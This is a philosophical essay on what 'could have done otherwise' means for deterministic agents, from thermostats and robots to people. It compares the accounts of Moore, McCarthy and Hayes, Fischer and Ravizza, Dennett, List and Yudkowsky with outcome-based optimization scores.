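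Van Inwagen replies by inviting Moore's followers to replace every "could have" in his premises with "would have, if he had chosen". If the new premises are all true, the argument succeeds on their terms. If one is false, he concludes that the translation is bad, because he has already defended the original premises. His reply is only as strong as that defense, which Lewis's distinction gives Moore's followers a reason to question.

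Moore also gave the example of a ship that could have gone faster, which he took to mean that it would have done so if its officers had chosen. Austin points out that the officers who choose are then separate from the ship that has the ability. Similarly, when an engineer installs a random policy in the thermostat, "it could have cooled the room" describes what she could have made the thermostat do.

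McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, define what a deterministic machine can do. They wanted a computer program to be able to reason about its options without denying that it is deterministic. They represent the world as a set of connected machines. To find out what one of them can do, they disconnect its output wires and replace its signals with signals from outside. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of those outside signals would bring it about.

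Their example has three machines. The second is a counter that starts at 0 and adds the signals it receives. The first machine sends it a 2 and then a 1 at every later step, while the third sends only zeros. The counter therefore goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 4, and never shows 1. But the first machine *can* make it show 1, because an outsider who controlled its wire could send a 1 at the first step. The third machine can't, because anything it sent would be added to the first machine's 2.

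By this definition, what a machine can do depends only on its place in the system, not on its own workings. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counterintuitive for people. If we cut the connection at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut it at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut it deeper still, at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the president's private telephone number because he doesn't know it, though he can dial those digits if someone reads them out.

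The location of the cut also matters for the heater that jammed at +1. If the engineer replaces the heater's output, the jammed device can cool the room as well as a working one, which is why the two devices tied at 2 bits when we replaced their policies. If she instead replaces the signal from the thermostat's circuit to the heater, the device can't cool the room, because the jammed heater won't respond to any signal.

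McCarthy and Hayes give two definitions for cases in which other signals may arrive from outside. The first requires a single sequence of outputs (a blind policy) that would succeed whatever signals arrive, while the second lets the outputs depend on what the machine receives (a sighted policy). Suppose someone may open a window before the heater acts, which would cool the cold room by another degree. No single setting works both with and without the open window, so the thermostat can't guarantee 20 degrees by the first definition. It can by the second if its sensor registers the difference, because a policy could then add one degree when the window is shut and two when it is open.

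What an agent can do also depends on how we divide the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one machine and all the bodies as another, and who would give strange answers about who can do what. They argue that if a system can be divided into parts with few signals between them, there is very unlikely to be a second way to do it, so our usual division into people and things is probably special. This is a good reason to treat the thermostat and the room as separate, but it doesn't settle how to divide the thermostat itself. In his 1984 letter *Free will and determinism*, McCarthy says that the original paper should have made clearer how many different systems the various uses of "can" require.

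### Changing the reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza keep the agent's way of making decisions fixed and vary the reasons she faces. They call the process that produced the action the "mechanism", and ask how the same mechanism would respond if there were good reasons to act differently.

They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. To be responsible, an agent needs a mechanism that recognizes reasons in an understandable pattern and that would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. The pattern requirement rules out cases like that of a killer on a ferry who would have spared his victims only if he had noticed someone smoking a particular kind of pipe, since he does not respond to the reasons against killing.

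A thermostat has simple counterparts of both capacities. A dead sensor would destroy its receptivity, and a jammed heater its reactivity. When it works, the thermostat responds to every "reason" it can encounter.

The requirement for reactivity is very weak. Alfred Mele describes an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for ten years and wouldn't leave even for his daughter's wedding next door. He would run outside if the house caught fire. His mechanism therefore reacts to one sufficient reason, but it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding. A thermostat that ignored all its readings except an extreme one would pass the same test, although it would be useless for ordinary temperature control.

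Varying a person's reasons also differs somewhat from corrupting a sensor. When the engineer shuffles the readings, the room stays cold and the thermostat receives false information. When Fischer and Ravizza imagine that an agent has a reason to stay home, they usually imagine that the reason is real, so the circumstances have changed too. They ask whether the action would have changed, while the engineer asks whether the room would have missed its target temperature.

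Unlike Moore, Fischer and Ravizza don't need to show that a determined agent could have done otherwise. They distinguish guidance control, which an agent has when it acts from its own mechanism and that mechanism is responsive to reasons, from regulative control, which also requires alternatives. A student driver who steers right on her own has guidance control, even if an instructor with a second wheel would have turned the car right had she not done so. Determinism may rule out regulative control, but they hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility, as Frankfurt's cases also suggest.

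### Changing the circumstances

Daniel Dennett approached the problem from an engineer's point of view in 1984. He imagines a deterministic robot that has done something foolish, and designers who ask whether it could have done otherwise. Since they already know that it would do the same thing again in exactly the same state, they must be asking what it would do in similar situations, including ones in which its pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output only looks random, is in a different state.

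Suppose the robot used such a generator to choose a path and rolled into a ditch. The designers rerun the approach from 1,000 different generator states. If the robot falls in three times, it was unlucky and could easily have done otherwise, but if it falls in 900 times, the designers have a design flaw to fix.

Austin had insisted on the opposite approach. He imagines missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it in different conditions or if he had tried, since he did try. He thinks that, in the ordinary sense of "can", an ability may sometimes fail for no reason. He recognizes that this conflicts with the view of a believer in scientific explanation, who will say that something must have made him miss and so made him unable to succeed.

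In a deterministic world, a golfer who misses a putt would miss it every time in exactly the same conditions, so he could not have holed it in Austin's sense of "could have". Yet Austin says that further experiments might confirm that the golfer could have holed it. Christopher Taylor and Dennett (2002) object that no such experiment could reproduce the same conditions. The golfer would take more putts of about the same length on about the same grass, and holing nearly all of them would be evidence about what he can do in similar conditions.

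This objection is good because it shows that Austin's own evidence supports Dennett's kind of ability. Austin could reply that the other putts are evidence of a general ability, and that he failed when he exercised it this time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* finds this distinction between general abilities, opportunities and particular exercises throughout his work. But in a deterministic world, that putt could have gone differently only if something else had been different.

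Dennett accepts that a determined agent could not have done otherwise given the exact microscopic state of the universe. *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (Brincker, 2015) explains that he thinks this shouldn't worry us, because we could never tell whether alternatives were open in that exact state. His critics answer that options that exist only from our limited point of view are an illusion.

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, tries to show that agents can really have alternatives under determinism, without adding a condition such as "if she had chosen differently". He distinguishes what is physically possible, given the complete state of the world, from what is possible for an agent, given a coarser description of her and her surroundings. Many physical states can fit the same coarse description, and they may lead to different actions. Determinism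 can therefore hold for the physical states while more than one action remains possible for the agent. List later applied the same reasoning to AI systems, whose logic gates may be deterministic even if our best account of their behavior includes goals and choices.

Which actions are possible for a thermostat depends on how we describe the room. If we describe it only as "off target", the thermostat could warm or cool it, because the room could be one degree too cold or too warm. If we describe it as "cold", the thermostat can only warm it, however much the molecules differ from one cold morning to the next.

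List would choose the description that best explains the agent's behavior, and he argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals always assume a choice among options. An economist who explains what someone bought has to start from what else she could have bought. But List's conclusion seems to depend more on this assumption than on the coarse description. If an agent's beliefs and values determine her choice as firmly as "cold" determines what the thermostat does, the coarse state also leads to only one action. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further and presents a probabilistic model, based on List's own assumptions, in which physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

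### What a search can reach

Another approach locates the alternatives inside the decision process. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from a simple planning program that searches for a route from a starting state to a goal. The program keeps a list of states it knows how to reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the list. It has to treat its own basic actions as reachable from the beginning, or it would have nothing to search.

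Yudkowsky thinks that "I could" is how this label feels to a mind that works similarly. A person can truly say that she could jump off a cliff if she wanted to, even if it is physically impossible that she will because her brain will never choose it. The search must consider several actions before it selects one, and it can't identify which one it will select until it has finished.

McCarthy (2005) reached a similar view from the logic of planning. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* describes greedy John, who has two possible actions, one that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million. A list of these actions and their results is a nondeterministic theory, because it doesn't specify which action John will take. Adding the rule that John does whatever makes him richer makes the theory deterministic. John uses the first theory to reach a decision that the second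 theory predicts.

By this standard, a chess program that compares moves has a simple kind of free will, but a tic-tac-toe program that looks up each position in a table does not, even if it makes the same moves as a tic-tac-toe program that compares them. The thermostat's policy is a table with three entries, so it has no alternatives in this sense. A more elaborate thermostat could predict the result of each of the four settings and pick the best. It would behave the same way as the ordinary one every morning, and the two would get the same score whether we varied the policy, the reading or the starting temperature.

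McCarthy proposed an experiment that might distinguish such systems. An ape pulls a lever that sends a treat bouncing off six baffles to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 arrangements. If the ape practices on 32 of them and then succeeds on the rest without further trial and error, it is probably predicting the results instead of remembering them, because a table of past cases would have no entries for the new arrangements.

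### Holding the past and the laws fixed

Suppose the engineer asks whether each device could have subtracted a degree on the cold morning, when both of them added one.

| What "could have" allows to differ | Working thermostat | Heater jammed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's choice of signal (Moore) | Yes | No |
| The heater's output (McCarthy and Hayes) | Yes | Yes |
| The reasons, or readings (Fischer and Ravizza) | Yes | No |
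| Small details of a cold morning (Dennett) | No | No |
| Anything consistent with "off target" (List) | Yes | No |
| The option a search considers (Yudkowsky) | No search | No search |
| Nothing | No | No |

An incompatibilist will say that only the last row answers the question. The past and the laws fixed the circuit's signal, the heater's output, the reading and every detail of the room. Each "yes" therefore describes something that would have happened if the past or the laws had been different. A search can consider an option that the past and the laws rule out, but that doesn't make the option available. *No Easy Compatibilism* says that many philosophers are unwilling to deny the fixity of the past or of the laws.

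People use "could have" correctly without ever thinking about determinism, but that doesn't show that a determined agent could have done otherwise. Van Inwagen draws a comparison with the doctrine that God foresees every act and that no foreseen act is free. That doctrine obviously rules out free will, even though our everyday tests for whether someone could have acted differently don't mention God's foresight either.

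Compatibilists can fairly answer that the last row makes "can" useless. McCarthy and Hayes note that if we keep narrowing the meaning of the word, we end with a sense in which a person can do only what he actually does. An agent deciding what to do can't use that sense, because it would need to know its decision first. The talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* points out that an agent that weighs the consequences of several actions will achieve its goals better than one that does nothing because the future is already settled.

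This answer explains why we need the other senses, but it doesn't show that any of them is enough for moral responsibility. Someone could accept that the judge needs to consider both options and still think it unfair to blame him for an action settled before he was born.

The scores for controllers don't depend on whether a determined agent could have done otherwise. "The room would have stayed cold under most other policies" is a claim about what would have happened, and van Inwagen's own second premise is a claim of that kind. An incompatibilist can therefore give the thermostat its score of 2 bits and still deny that it could have done anything else.

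### Actions, outcomes and reliability

Philosophers usually ask whether an agent could have acted differently, while an optimization score depends on the outcome. When a backup thermostat is ready, the first thermostat scores 0, even though it could still have cooled the room in McCarthy and Hayes's sense. The jammed heater, by contrast, scores 2 bits if we replace its output at random, even though no signal from its circuit could have changed what it did.

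Ability also doesn't depend on probability. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition, a machine can bring about a result if even one sequence of outputs would do it, whereas the improbability score depends on how rare such sequences are. If the president's private number has ten digits, a random ten-digit sequence matches it one time in 10 billion, so anyone who dials it scores about 33 bits, whether they knew the number or guessed it. *Possibility and Could-ness* similarly warns against confusing the probability expressed by "I could have a heart attack at any time" with the ability expressed by "I could have one any time I wanted."

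The largest difference concerns reliability. Suppose one golfer holes 19 out of 20 short putts and another holes half. After a miss, "I could have holed it" is more convincing from the better golfer. The worse golfer can more convincingly say "I could have missed it" after a success, but nobody would count that as a skill. Yet if we scored a successful putt by comparing it with similar putts by the same player, the worse golfer would score higher, just as the jammed heater did when we redrew the starting temperature.

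Dennett's designers were investigating a mistake, so they hoped to find that the robot would usually have done something else. After a success, they would hope to find that it would usually have done the same thing. For example, a thermostat that heated a cold room would be a worse thermostat if it might have cooled the room had a few molecules been in different places.

Something similar may be true of people. When the Catholic Church asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett takes this as a free choice by a man who could not have acted differently. List thinks that Luther did have an alternative but couldn't have taken it without giving up his values, which he was unwilling to do. On either reading, his firmness doesn't reduce his responsibility. Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that a person deserves blame only if she could have done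 otherwise, but can deserve praise for a good act even if her character made any other act impossible.

On List's account of causal control, an agent can get credit for reliability even if it could not have failed. A mental state, such as the intention to vote yes, controls an action, such as raising an arm, if the person would not have acted without it and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. If we replace the intention with the reading "cold", the working thermostat meets both conditions. The jammed heater fails the first because it would have added a degree whatever the reading was. A thermostat with a loose wire that happened to make contact this morning fails the second.
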